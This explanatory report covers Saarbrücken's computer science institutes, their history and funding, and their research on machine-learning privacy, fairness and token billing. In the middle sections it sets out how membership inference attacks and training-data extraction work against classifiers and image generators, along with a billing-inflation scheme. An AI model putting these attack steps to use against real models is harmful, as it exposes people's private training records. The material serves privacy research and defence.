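# Saarland and Saarbrücken as a centre of research on AI and AI security

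## Which institutions make up the Saarbrücken research centre, and how did they come to be there?

Saarland is a state in south-west Germany, bordering France and Luxembourg. About one million people live there, fewer than in any other German state except the city-state of Bremen. Coal and steel dominated its economy from the nineteenth century on, and car making joined them later. In the capital, Saarbrücken, a cluster of computer science institutes has grown up on and around the grounds of Saarland University. The institutes and three of the university's departments (computer science, mathematics, and language science) are together called the Saarland Informatics Campus. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics reported in *Kurt Mehlhorn awarded the Saarland Order of Merit* (2025) that the campus had 1,000 researchers and 2,800 students from 81 countries.

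Five institutions form its core.

| Institution | Began | Owner | Main source of money | Sites outside Saarland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Computer Science, Saarland University | 1969 | State university | Saarland | None |
| German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) | 1988 | Non-profit company with industrial and university shareholders | Research projects for public bodies and industry | Kaiserslautern, Bremen, Oldenburg, Osnabrück, Darmstadt, Berlin, Lübeck, Trier |
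| Max Planck Institute for Informatics | 1988, at work from 1990 | Max Planck Society | Federal government and the states | None |
| Max Planck Institute for Software Systems | 2004 | Max Planck Society | Federal government and the states | Kaiserslautern |
| CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security | Helmholtz centre since 2019 | Federal government and Saarland | Federal government (90 percent) and Saarland (10 percent) | Hannover, Dortmund, Stuttgart, Munich |

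### The university department

The department came first, and in its early years it was lucky and came close to failing. Reinhard Wilhelm's *Ein Flaggschiff der neuen Zeit* (2009) gives the fullest account. Wilhelm has been a professor there since 1978 and took part in much of what he describes. His account begins around 1960 with Johannes Dörr, a professor of applied mathematics who heard some of the first German lectures on computing and hired two mathematicians from the laboratories of the electronics firm Telefunken. One of them, Wolfgang Händler, obtained the university's first computer, a Zuse Z22, and worked on learning procedures and computational linguistics before leaving for Hannover. The other, Günter Hotz, stayed and on 1 April 1969 became full professor of applied mathematics and computer science, one of the first people in Germany to hold such a chair.

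German states pay for their universities, and a new subject usually has to take its money from older ones. To avoid this, Gerhard Stoltenberg, then the federal science minister, offered to refund 70 percent of what a state spent on a new computer science course, provided that the state paid the whole cost after 1977. Fourteen courses opened across the country on these terms. Saarland's application promised four professorial chairs and somewhat overstated the department's existing equipment, because the ministry in Bonn gave more to departments that were already well equipped.

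In 1974 every chair holder except Hotz left. Computer science had already dropped out of the university's budget estimates when the remaining staff and the university's leadership persuaded the state ministry to keep the four professorships. Three years later the federal money ended. The ministry did not fully keep its promise, and the department lost many posts. Wilhelm doubts that the department would have survived without leftover federal money that the federal government had already written off and the researchers could spend freely.

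The recovery depended on appointing young academics. Kurt Mehlhorn, who works on algorithms, was offered a chair in his mid-twenties but was too young to hold it, so he filled it as a visiting professor for a year. In 1987 Hotz, Mehlhorn and their colleague Wolfgang Paul won the Leibniz Prize, the highest award of the German Research Foundation (DFG), which funds much of the country's university research. Computer science was one of the university's three cheapest departments, level with mathematics and with art and classical studies, according to budgets that outside evaluators published after a review that began in 1998. Other departments had attributed its success to money.

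By then the state government supported the department. Oskar Lafontaine, minister-president from 1985, appointed Heinz Schwärtzel to head a commission on technology policy. Schwärtzel came from Saarland and ran computing research at Siemens. His commission called for a massive expansion of computer science, and between 1988 and 1990 Saarland gained a Max Planck institute, an international meeting centre and DFKI.

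According to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Departments and Research Institutes*, 56 professors from the university and the institutes now teach 24 degree courses, many in English.

### DFKI

DFKI came to Saarbrücken through a joint bid by Saarland and neighbouring Rhineland-Palatinate. Hotz arranged the bid when the search began for the site of a national AI centre, and the founders chose both Saarbrücken and Kaiserslautern. Wolfgang Wahlster, a Saarbrücken professor, became a director, and Schwärtzel chaired the supervisory board for the first six years.

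DFKI is the only one of the five institutions that industry partly owns. According to DFKI's newsletter (2019), its shareholders included Bosch, Intel, Microsoft's German subsidiary, SAP, Volkswagen and the car-parts maker ZF, alongside the universities of Saarland, Bremen and Kaiserslautern. The federal government and four states have seats on the supervisory board, according to DFKI's *Company Profile*, and its funding comes from research projects for the European Union, federal ministries, the states, the DFG and companies. This ties DFKI to applied work. Its 29 research departments develop software functions and prototypes for particular users, and must keep winning contracts to pay their staff.

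DFKI has nonetheless grown quickly. In 2018 it had 620 professional staff and a budget of about 49 million euros; it now has about 960 staff, plus 600 graduate students. Revenue in its annual accounts for 2025 (*Jahresabschluss 2025*) was 119.6 million euros, but this includes a good deal of work from earlier years, because DFKI books a project as revenue when it is complete. Without that work, output in 2025 was 93.8 million euros, slightly less than the 96.2 million of 2024. Staff costs were 72.1 million euros, and the surplus was under 50,000 euros. These figures cover all of DFKI's sites, not only Saarbrücken.

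The outstanding project of DFKI's first decade was Verbmobil, a system for translating spontaneous speech between people negotiating with each other. Wahlster was scientific director of its consortium from 1993 to 2000. His *Verbmobil* (1993) describes a design in which the system would translate on demand, and would vary the depth of its analysis so that it could answer in close to real time. The first version handled appointments for business meetings, as Nübel explains in *End-to-End Evaluation in VERBMOBIL I*. Both speakers had to understand some English. A German or Japanese speaker spoke English as far as possible, switched to their native language when stuck, and had the machine translate that part into English. *Verbmobil*, by Bub, Wahlster and Waibel, reports that an early system translated 74.2 percent of the German speech it received.

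The final system ran five translation methods side by side:

- statistical translation, which learned from pairs of translated sentences;
- case-based translation, which reused stored examples;
- substring-based translation, which matched stretches of words;
- translation by dialogue act, which worked out what the speaker was doing (proposing a date, say) and expressed that in the other language;
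- semantic transfer, which analysed the meaning of the sentence and carried it over.

The system had to choose between translations from competing methods, each of which attached a confidence value to its output. The values were not directly comparable, since a method could give a wrong translation a high value. Ćavar, Küssner and Tidhar (2000), in *From Human Evaluation to Automatic Selection of Good Translations*, had people judge translations from four of the methods and used the judgments to learn how to rescale each method's confidence values. The system could then pick the best segments and join them.

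In the project's closing volume, *Verbmobil: Foundations of Speech-to-Speech Translation*, the developers rated more than 80 percent of translations approximately correct and 90 percent of dialogue tasks successful. "Approximately correct" is a lenient standard, and the dialogues covered only appointments and travel plans.

The comparison between the methods had more lasting interest. A group in Aachen had built the statistical one, and Ney, Och and Vogel (2001) described how it worked. For a source sentence *f*, the program looks for the target sentence *e* with the highest value of P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*). A language model estimates P(*e*), the probability that *e* is a natural sentence. P(*f* | *e*), the probability of *f* given *e*, combines an alignment model of which words correspond with a lexicon model of how single words translate. In a large end-to-end evaluation, the statistical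 method made significantly fewer errors. Its own builders reported this result, but machine translation as a whole moved to statistical methods in the years that followed.

DFKI's current work on trusted AI in Saarbrücken includes CERTAIN, the Centre for European Research in Trusted AI. The European Regional Development Fund, which the EU uses to support weaker regional economies, partly funds CERTAIN. In 2019, ZF joined with DFKI and the neighbouring security institute CISPA to start a centre for AI and cybersecurity.

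### The two Max Planck institutes

The Max Planck Society, Germany's main organisation for basic research, had no institute devoted to computer science before it chose Saarbrücken. Wilhelm attributes the choice to the reputation of the university's computer science department. Several evaluations had ranked the department near the top in Germany. When asked which subject at the university could justify an institute, the DFG's president, Eugen Seibold, named computer science without hesitation because of the three Leibniz Prizes of 1987.

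According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *History*, the Max Planck Society established the institute in 1988, and work began in 1990 with Mehlhorn as founding director. He led a department for algorithms, and a second department, for the logic of programming, followed in 1991 under Harald Ganzinger. The institute has since moved a long way towards AI, adding a department for computer vision and machine learning in 2010 and another for visual computing and AI in 2021. It also studies the internet's architecture. It has 140 scientists, including 91 doctoral students.

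Like DFKI, its sister institute, the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, has sites in both Rhineland-Palatinate and Saarland. The Max Planck Society's senate approved the institute on 19 November 2004, with equal sites in Kaiserslautern and Saarbrücken, as the institute announced in *MPI-SWS is founded* (2004). Peter Druschel, a specialist in distributed systems, came from Rice University in Houston to be founding director in March 2005. The institute studies how to make computing systems efficient, dependable, secure and usable. It also studies privacy in practice, including online tracking.

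Neither institute depends on a single state's budget. The federal government provides half of the Max Planck Society's core funding and the states together provide the other half. The society then divides the money among its institutes. Directors can therefore pursue research that no customer has asked for, which DFKI's departments can rarely do.

### CISPA

CISPA grew out of the university. Michael Backes, a cryptographer who took his doctorate in Saarbrücken in 2002, returned from IBM Research in 2005 and became head of a competence centre for security there. In 2015 the neighbouring Max Planck institute's website *25th Anniversary of MPI-INF* still listed CISPA under an older name, the Center for Security, Privacy and Accountability. The centre then became a separate company. According to CISPA's *Bericht zum Public Corporate Governance Kodex des Bundes*, a yearly report on how the centre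 is run, the supervisory board first formed in December 2018, and 2024 was the centre's sixth year as a full member of the Helmholtz Association, which brings together Germany's large national research centres. Full membership therefore began in 2019. Backes was founding director and chairman of the management until he left in September 2026.

The federal government and Saarland own CISPA and share its core funding in a ratio of nine to one. According to CISPA's accounts for 2025, *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, core funding came to €56.3 million, of which the federal government paid €50.6 million and Saarland €5.6 million. The federal government also provided €3.8 million for particular projects, and other funders provided €6.9 million.

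These terms are attractive for a small state. When the federal programme ended in 1977, Saarland had to fund its computer scientists alone, and it cut posts. At CISPA, the federal government contributes nine euros for every euro from the state, and this funding has no end date. In return, the state shares control with the federal government. In 2025 its minister-president, Anke Rehlinger, was deputy chair of the supervisory board, which also had a member for the federal government.

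The next table adds figures from CISPA's *Jahresabschluss und Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2023* and from CISPA's *Jahresabschluss und Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2024*.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 542 | 652 | 705 |
| Leading scientists ("faculty") | 40 | 41 | 43 |
| Income from grants (million euros) | 46.3 | 56.7 | 67.0 |
| Core funding within that (million euros) | 38.8 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
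| Personnel costs (million euros) | 32.4 | 41.1 | 48.9 |

Core funding has stayed at about 84 percent of grant income, so income from outside projects has grown no faster than the basic grant. The number of staff rose by about a fifth in both 2023 and 2024, but by only 8 percent in 2025, when seven leading scientists arrived and five left. Roughly one employee in six is a student assistant. In *Cutting-edge research for a secure digital future* (2025), CISPA promises at least 1,000 employees at the end of the growth phase, a target it is still far from reaching. Saarland is paying for a new campus in the nearby town of St. Ingbert to house them.

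Almost all of CISPA's staff work in Saarland. In 2025 it had 13 researchers in Hannover, seven in Dortmund and five in Stuttgart. It also opened a site in Munich after one of its leading scientists moved to the technical university there.

CISPA's original task was cybersecurity and data protection. It has since moved into AI, and by trustworthy AI it means, above all, machine learning that is robust and protects sensitive data such as medical images. This work has a separate budget, which began as a pilot programme in 2023 and stood at 9.8 million euros in 2025. In June 2025 CISPA's funders made three quarters of that money permanent, which comes to 7.35 million euros from 2026. Because the decision came so late, CISPA could not plan with the full sum for 2025 and carried part of it over into 2026.

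CISPA is also not yet part of the normal Helmholtz procedure for core funding, in which the association's centres put their research programmes through a common review every seven years. While CISPA is still growing, an annual business plan sets its budget. To prepare for the move to the normal procedure, an international panel reviewed the centre in June 2025 and gave it the top mark, "outstanding", in all three categories.

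### What connects them

The institutes are legally independent of the university and are linked to it mainly through shared staff. Under a joint appointment, a researcher holds a chair at the university but works mainly for an institute, which pays the salary. Backes had such an appointment, and in 2024 CISPA paid the university about 43,000 euros towards his civil-service pension on top of his salary. The institutes' senior researchers belong to the university's computer science department, which is why a small state university can offer so many specialised courses. Three of the university's degree programmes come from cooperation with CISPA.

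In 2001 the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and the university started a joint graduate school for doctoral students, which the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems later joined. It has been called the International Max Planck Research School on Trustworthy Computing since 2020, and the university in Kaiserslautern is a partner.

Large grants have also brought the institutions together. In 2007 the campus won funding for a graduate school and a research cluster through Germany's Excellence Initiative, a national competition for university research. The cluster studied how people and computers communicate through speech, images and other channels, and ran until 2019 with the Max Planck Institute for Informatics as a core partner. Later DFG programmes on the campus have dealt with privacy, software whose behaviour people can understand, and models that combine neural networks with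 explicit knowledge.

The same concentration of researchers has attracted companies. Intel ran an institute for visual computing with the university, DFKI and both Max Planck institutes from 2009 to 2018. In 2022, Google began a long-term partnership on visual computing and AI with the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. Since 2021, the Federal Office for Information Security, Germany's cybersecurity agency, has had a branch on the campus that works mainly on the security of AI systems and safe digitalisation.

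Schloss Dagstuhl, the meeting centre of 1990, is a country house at Wadern in the north of the state, away from the other institutions. Hotz, as a member of the council that advises the German governments on science, had pressed for a place where computer scientists could meet, modelled on a mathematics institute in the Black Forest. Schwärtzel led the search that found the house. About 2,500 researchers from around the world now go there each year for seminars, mostly by invitation. Its staff also maintain dblp, a bibliography of computer science that researchers use worldwide.

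## What has Saarbrücken found out about secure, private and fair machine learning?

Much of CISPA's work on trustworthy AI concerns privacy, especially how much an outsider can learn about the training data by querying a finished model. The risk is clearest in medicine. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can work out that a person's record was in the training data learns that person's diagnosis. The Max Planck Institute for Software Systems has studied fairness and, more recently, whether users of language models can check what they pay for.

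### Membership inference

Researchers call the test for such leaks membership inference. It works because a model tends to be more confident about records from its training data. A classifier, which sorts records into categories, usually returns a probability for each category. It might put a photo at 99 percent "cat" if the photo was in its training data, and at 70 percent if the photo is new. The simplest attack has three steps:

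1. Send the record to the model and note the highest probability in the answer.
2. Compare that number with a threshold.
3. If the number is above the threshold, guess that the record was in the training data.

The first attack of this kind on machine learning came from outside Saarbrücken and took more work. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested it on models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. Their attacker trained several "shadow models" to imitate the target. The attacker knew which records had gone into each shadow model, and so could use the shadow models' answers to train further models to tell members of the training data from non-members. The attacker had to copy the target's structure and, in most tests, have data of the same kind as the target's training data.

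Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *ML-Leaks*, dropped these assumptions one at a time. Most of the team worked at CISPA, including the centre's director, Michael Backes. They first replaced the ten shadow models with one. Then they let it differ from the target in size. For an attacker who did not know the target's type either, they combined three types of classifier. Next they trained the shadow model on unrelated data. Their last attacker had no shadow model and used only the three steps above. This attacker sent the target random inputs, such as images of random pixels, which could not have been in the training data, and set the threshold at the confidence that only a tenth of them exceeded.

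The team used eight data sets, including photographs, shopping records, locations and newsgroup posts. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 categories, the attack with one shadow model had a precision and recall of 0.95, meaning that 95 percent of the records it flagged had been in the training data and that it found 95 percent of the training records. The older attack with ten shadow models scored 0.95 and 0.94. With a shadow model trained on newsgroup posts instead of photos, the new attack still reached 0.94 and 0.93 against the photo classifier. The attack without any shadow model was slightly less precise, and it worked badly on some data sets.

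CIFAR-100 was a favourable case for the attacker. Half of the test records were members, so guessing would have given a precision of 0.5. The photo classifier was also badly overfitted, meaning that it had memorised its training data and learned little that applied to new photos. It recognised only 22 percent of new photos, 78 percentage points fewer than in training. On a data set of census records, where the gap was 2 points, the attack did about as well as guessing. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly removes connections during training, cut the attack's scores on the photo classifier to 0.61 and 0.60 and lowered the classifier's accuracy by one percentage point. But the attack also worked on Google's commercial service of the time, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.89 on shopping records.

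Membership inference later proved much weaker against large generative models, which learn from far more data. Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic's group at CISPA found an exception in image generators that work like language models (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025, *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*). These generators build a picture from small units called tokens, predicting each from the ones before. Most earlier generators were diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step.

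The models in the study learn to produce pictures both with and without a label that names the subject. The attacker measures how much the label raises the probability the model assigns to a picture's tokens. This increase tends to be larger for training pictures. The researchers tested this on 10,000 training pictures and 10,000 others, and set the threshold so that only 1 percent of the others were wrongly identified as training pictures.

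| Model | Training pictures detected | Detected out of 1,000 training pictures | False alarms out of 1,000 other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR, largest version (2.1 billion parameters) | 94.57% | 946 | 10 |
| RAR, largest version | 49.80% | 498 | 10 |
| VAR, smallest version (310 million parameters) | 3.05% | about 30 | 10 |
| Most vulnerable diffusion model | 6.38% | 64 | 10 |

The reliability of a single alarm depends on what share of the tested records were in the training data. If only 10 out of 1,000 were, the attack on the largest VAR model would flag nine or ten of them and about ten of the other 990, so about half of the alarms would be false.

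The two kinds of model had faced different attacks, each tailored to its type, which could have skewed the comparison, so the team also ran one simple attack against both. It did better than guessing on the autoregressive models and failed on the diffusion models, which supports the view that the autoregressive design itself leaks more. Model size also affects leakage, as the table shows. The attack on autoregressive models also needs the probabilities of individual tokens. Anyone can compute these for a published model, as all the models in the study were, but not through a service that returns only pictures.

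Kowalczuk and colleagues also got the largest VAR model to reproduce 698 training pictures almost exactly, in 5,000 attempts. Earlier researchers had needed 175 million generated images to extract 50 such copies from a diffusion model. Each of the 5,000 attempts, however, began with a piece of the original picture. The experiment proves that the model has memorised the pictures, but it does not give attackers an easy way to extract pictures they don't already have part of.

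### Differential privacy

Adding noise to the models' answers did not help much: it weakened the attacks on the leakiest models only by spoiling their pictures. Differential privacy acts earlier, during training. It requires that the result of training be nearly the same whether or not any one record is in the data. Let M be the training procedure, D and D′ two data sets that differ in a single record, and S any set of possible results. M is differentially private if

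Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.1, so one person's record can raise the probability of any result by only about a tenth. At ε = 1, the factor is 2.7. At ε = 8, it is almost 3,000, so the formal guarantee is very weak.

The usual way to achieve this is to change how the model is trained. Training proceeds in small steps, each computed from a batch of records. At each step, the training program calculates how much each record would change the model, scales down any change that exceeds a fixed limit, averages the changes and adds random noise. The limit prevents any single record from changing the model much, and the noise hides most of the influence that remains.

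*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) measures what this achieves in practice. The team, again from Boenisch and Dziedzic's group, took language models already trained on a large public collection of text, trained them further on smaller data sets, as a hospital might do with its own records, and then attacked the resulting models. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over four ways of adapting Pythia 1B, a model with a billion parameters.

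| Data used for the further training | No protection | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the model's original training data | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Like the model's original training data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Differential privacy clearly helps, even at the weak setting of ε = 8, but the same ε can give quite different protection, so a hospital cannot tell from ε alone how exposed its patients are. Data that resembled the original training text leaked more, and it leaked about as much whether or not the model had already processed those exact records. The method of adaptation mattered more. With familiar data and ε = 8, the average AUC was 0.71 for LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and 0.90 for prefix tuning, which trains an added prefix for the model's input. It reached 0.98 in the worst case, when only the model's last layer was retrained on a set of dialogues.

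These attackers had a comparison model adapted to other records from the same data set. When an attacker had only the original Pythia model for comparison, the average AUC at ε = 8 was between 0.51 and 0.55. At ε = 0.1, the AUCs in the table are higher than about 0.55, the most that differential privacy should allow an attacker who relies only on the model under attack. The adapted comparison model probably explains this.

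Protecting privacy greatly reduces the quality of the pictures that image generators produce. In *Implementing Adaptations for Vision AutoRegressive Model*, Shaikh, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025) adapted the smallest VAR model to pictures of flowers. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures; lower is better. The model scored 13 without privacy, 60 at ε = 10 and 197 at ε = 1. Even at ε = 1,000, where the guarantee is meaningless, it scored 35. Training on 128 altered versions of each picture took about 128 times as much computation and improved the result only a little.

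The flower collection is a hard test because it has only 1,020 pictures, so each one has more influence on the model and takes more noise to hide. Private training worked better for the language models. Marek and colleagues found that it still improved them at their new task and did no noticeable harm elsewhere. So the standard defence does not yet suit the VAR family, whose largest version also leaked the most in the group's earlier study.

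### Equal error rates

A model that keeps its training data safe can still treat people unfairly. Anti-discrimination law commonly recognises two kinds of unfairness: disparate treatment, where a decision changes when only a person's sex or race changes, and disparate impact, where one group gets the favourable outcome more often than another. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems proposed a test for a third kind, disparate mistreatment, where a system makes mistakes about one group more often than about another.

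Let *y* be the truth about a person (1 or −1), *ŷ* the system's prediction, and *z* the person's group (0 or 1). Equal false positive rates mean that

P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | *z* = 0, *y* = −1) = P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | *z* = 1, *y* = −1)

and equal false negative rates mean that

P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | *z* = 0, *y* = 1) = P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | *z* = 1, *y* = 1).

Overall accuracy can hide a violation. Take two groups, each with 50 people who are truly positive and 50 who are truly negative:

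| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 10 | 20 |
| False negatives | 10 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 20/50 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 10/50 = 20% | 0/50 = 0% |

If a court uses the system to decide whom to detain before trial, and "positive" means dangerous, then harmless people in group B are twice as likely to be detained as those in group A. If a bank uses it to find people who will repay a loan, group A is worse off, because the bank turns away a fifth of its good borrowers and none of group B's. Which error rate should be equal depends on whom the error harms.

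Training a classifier to satisfy these equations directly is computationally very hard, so Zafar and colleagues used a substitute. They measured how far each misclassified person was from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and required that this distance have almost no statistical association with group membership. In their experiments, this often removed the difference in error rates with only a small loss of accuracy. Another team proposed at the same time to set a separate threshold for each group after training. Unlike the Max Planck method, which needs each person's group only during training, that approach needs it when the decision is made, and the law may forbid using it then.

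Equal error rates can conflict with other reasonable demands. If a classifier has a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 20 percent in two groups of 100 people, its flags can still be less reliable in one group than in the other. In the first group 50 people are truly positive, so the classifier correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 10 of the other 50, which makes one flag in five wrong. In the second group only 20 people are truly positive, so it correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags 16 of the other 80, which makes half of the flags wrong. The classifier also flags 50 percent of the first group and 32 percent of the second, which is disparate impact. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when the share of true positives differs between groups, a classifier cannot, except in trivial cases, have equal error rates and also make equally reliable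 predictions in both. Someone therefore has to choose between the criteria, even with more data or a better algorithm.

The test also requires knowing what the correct decision would have been. For example, a search shows whether a person stopped by the police carried a weapon. But in hiring, the only record is often the judgment of earlier managers, who may have been biased, and equal error rates measured against that record would reproduce any bias in it.

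### Paying by the token

Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, who wrote the fairness study with three others, has since studied a different imbalance, between companies that sell access to language models and their customers. He did that later work at the institute's Kaiserslautern site, where he is based, with co-authors in Potsdam and Tübingen but none in Saarbrücken.

Companies usually charge for language models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the answer "Damascus". The model may have produced it as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the company bills for four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer receives the same word either way and cannot tell how many tokens the model produced.

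One remedy is to make companies publish the probability of each token, so that customers can dispute an implausible split. Many models choose the next token only from a shortlist, the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to some value *p*. A billed token from outside the shortlist would expose the fraud. The researchers proved that finding the longest split that passes this check is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a dishonest company could still use a simple procedure that splits a few tokens, checks the result and bills honestly if the check fails. In tests on one small Llama model, this could overcharge customers by up to 11.2 percent at *p* = 0.99, 1.8 percent at *p* = 0.95 and 0.28 percent at *p* = 0.90. These figures come from 600 prompts, at a setting that makes the model's word choice unusually varied. The study offers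 no evidence that any company overcharges customers this way.

The team proposes charging by the character. They proved that, if the price of a text is the sum of its token prices, the company gains nothing by lying only if the price of each token is the sum of its character prices. If all characters have the same price, the only such tariff is a flat rate per character. A company could keep its average profit by multiplying its price per token by the usual number of tokens per character, although it would earn more on some texts and less on others.

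### CISPA's yearbook and the ELSA network

AI is only part of what CISPA studies. In its 2026 research yearbook, *CISPA Display*, CISPA (2026) presents work from the previous year in 17 short articles, about six of which deal with AI. One describes a method for detecting whether a developer trained a model on copyrighted pictures, which applies the idea behind membership inference for the benefit of the data's owners. Another covers a security scanner that uses a language model to navigate web applications. It found 12 previously unknown flaws in 20 applications, while an established scanner with the same attack module found three. Others deal with explainable AI in stroke treatment and with gaps in AI models' knowledge of the world's food. Most of the remaining articles are about conventional security, such as why website owners neglect updates.

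CISPA has also led a European network, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA). Mario Fritz, a CISPA researcher and co-author of *ML-Leaks*, coordinated it from its start in September 2022. Its 26 founding members were research institutions and companies. According to CISPA, the EU contributed about 7.5 million euros, and the United Kingdom and Switzerland a further 2.5 million. That is roughly 130,000 euros per member per year over the three years first planned, enough for one or two researchers each. Other grants presumably paid for much of the work that appeared under ELSA's name.

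The European Commission later extended the network by a year, to the end of August 2026, as idw's *European Research Network of Excellence “ELSA” Extended until August 2026* (2025) reported. Fifteen more members joined in September 2025. Shortly before the network ended, Plamen Angelov of Lancaster University, who led one of its work packages, counted more than 200 publications, four fifths of them at leading venues, and more than 60 pieces of software (Angelov 2026, in *ELSA*). ELSA also ran a public benchmark platform where researchers can compare methods, and its members advised the EU on implementing the AI Act. Twelve start-ups and small firms received 60,000 euros each. The network's research included attacks on language models and defences against them.

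ELSA scheduled its last general assembly for May 2026 at CISPA in Saarbrücken. Part of its work continues as the European Lighthouse for Secure and Safe Intelligent Systems (ELSIS), now with funding from the federal research ministry. The tasks in CISPA's job notice *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI-Based Technology Forecasting, Foresight & Trustworthy AI Policy*, for Fritz's group in St. Ingbert, include two rounds of forecasts about AI's capabilities and dangers, with reports due after 24 and 36 months, and a research agenda for secure AI in Europe. The holder of a second post would map who in Europe works on secure AI and coordinate the network's benchmarks.

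## What does the Saarland government want from AI, and what does it pay for?

The Saarland government funds AI research mainly because it wants new companies and jobs to replace those the state is losing in heavy industry and car making. Most of its money in this field goes into one building project, a campus for CISPA in St. Ingbert that may cost up to €350 million, and far less goes to AI research projects.

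### The economic problem

Saarland's last coal mine closed in 2012. Ford, for decades one of the state's largest employers, ended car production in Saarlouis in November 2025. The steelworks are still running but have begun an expensive conversion from coal to hydrogen and electricity. The consultancy DIW Econ and the ifo Institute, an economic research institute, found that no other German state faces such intense restructuring, according to a Harvard Kennedy School case study of the Transformation Fund. Saarland has many energy-intensive companies and few other industries to fall back on.

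The state has little money of its own to respond with. It receives €400 million a year from the federal government to help bring its debts under control. In November 2026 it needed a supplementary budget to pay its civil servants and pensioners more, as Rhein-Zeitung reported in *Nachtragshaushalt für höhere Beamtengehälter an der Saar* (2026).

### The Transformation Fund

The government therefore borrowed to finance its Transformation Fund. The fund totals just under €3 billion, almost €3,000 per inhabitant, and by July 2026 there was money for nearly 50 projects, according to ntv's *Geld für fast 50 Transformations-Projekte im Saarland* (2026).

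The debt brake in Germany's constitution allows a state to borrow on this scale only in a natural disaster or in an emergency that is beyond the state's control and seriously damages its finances. Saarland's parliament declared such an emergency in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices. In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that emergency loans may cover only the year for which parliament has declared the emergency. Parliament must therefore renew the declaration every year, and must justify it in more detail the longer the emergency lasts.

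The parliamentary groups of the governing Social Democrats (SPD) and the opposition Christian Democrats (CDU), which together won 48 of the 51 seats at the last election, jointly proposed the emergency declaration for 2026. Their *Feststellung einer außergewöhnlichen Notsituation* (2025) provides for loans of up to about €906 million. Repayment must begin by 2035 and may take 40 years.

A 2025 reform of the debt brake also lets states borrow a small amount without an emergency. Saarland's allowance is about €175 million a year, but the conditions of the federal aid will probably reduce it to €95 million. The CDU parliamentary group (2025) accused the government of accepting the reform's terms without objection, although they carry serious risks for the state.

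The case for the emergency has changed since 2022. Energy prices have fallen far below their peak, though in July 2025 electricity for future delivery still cost almost three times its pre-2020 average, and gas more than twice its earlier price. The two parties now rely more on investments that companies have already begun, such as the conversion of the steelworks, which would lose much of their value if state support ended. They also argue that the cost of projects approved in earlier years is enough to justify an emergency in 2026. On that reasoning, a state could prolong an emergency by starting long projects. In their defence, the parties say the court recommended yearly declarations for long crises.

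A campus for security researchers does not directly address energy prices. But the SPD and CDU groups say that the law requires only that the measures as a whole suit the emergency, and that new industries would make the state less dependent on energy-intensive ones.

The projects listed in their motion add up to about €2.14 billion. The table shows the largest projects and those most closely related to computing.

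| Project | Approved (million euros) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion of the steelworks | 780.9 | 36% |
| CISPA campus in St. Ingbert | 350.1 | 16% |
| Wolfspeed chip factory in Ensdorf | 156.2 | 7% |
| Preparation of industrial sites | 150.3 | 7% |
| New uses for the Ford site in Saarlouis | 105.0 | 5% |
| School buildings | 100.0 | 5% |
| Centre for quantum technologies, Saarland University | 54.0 | 3% |
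| Factory of the drug manufacturer Vetter | 47.0 | 2% |
| Scheer School of Digital Sciences, Saarland University | 25.0 | 1% |
| All other projects | 374.6 | 17% |

Approved money is not always spent. Wolfspeed, an American chip maker, for example, shelved its plans for Ensdorf in 2024. The fund has no separate budget for AI. The CISPA campus and the Scheer School, which teaches and researches digital subjects, together account for €375 million, or 17.5 percent of the total. Without the campus, the share is about 1 percent. Some of the other research projects also use AI, so these figures are only a rough guide.

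### Strategy and the CDU's motion

It is unclear whether the state government has an AI strategy of its own. Neither the motion on the fund nor the CDU's motion on AI mentions one. In practice AI comes under innovation, one of the fund's three branches, alongside industry and infrastructure. Responsibility is divided between the Ministry of Finance and Science, which deals with research, and the Ministry for Economic Affairs, which deals with innovation and digital policy. The draft budget for 2026 and 2027 sets aside about €45 million a year to digitise the state's administration and €15 million a year for digital education, but neither sum is specifically for AI.

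The innovation branch's main aims are to move research results into local companies faster, help people start new ones, and attract federal money to the universities and institutes. The government spreads its support across many fields, including hydrogen, quantum technology, new materials and recycling, because it does not want to depend on a single technology.

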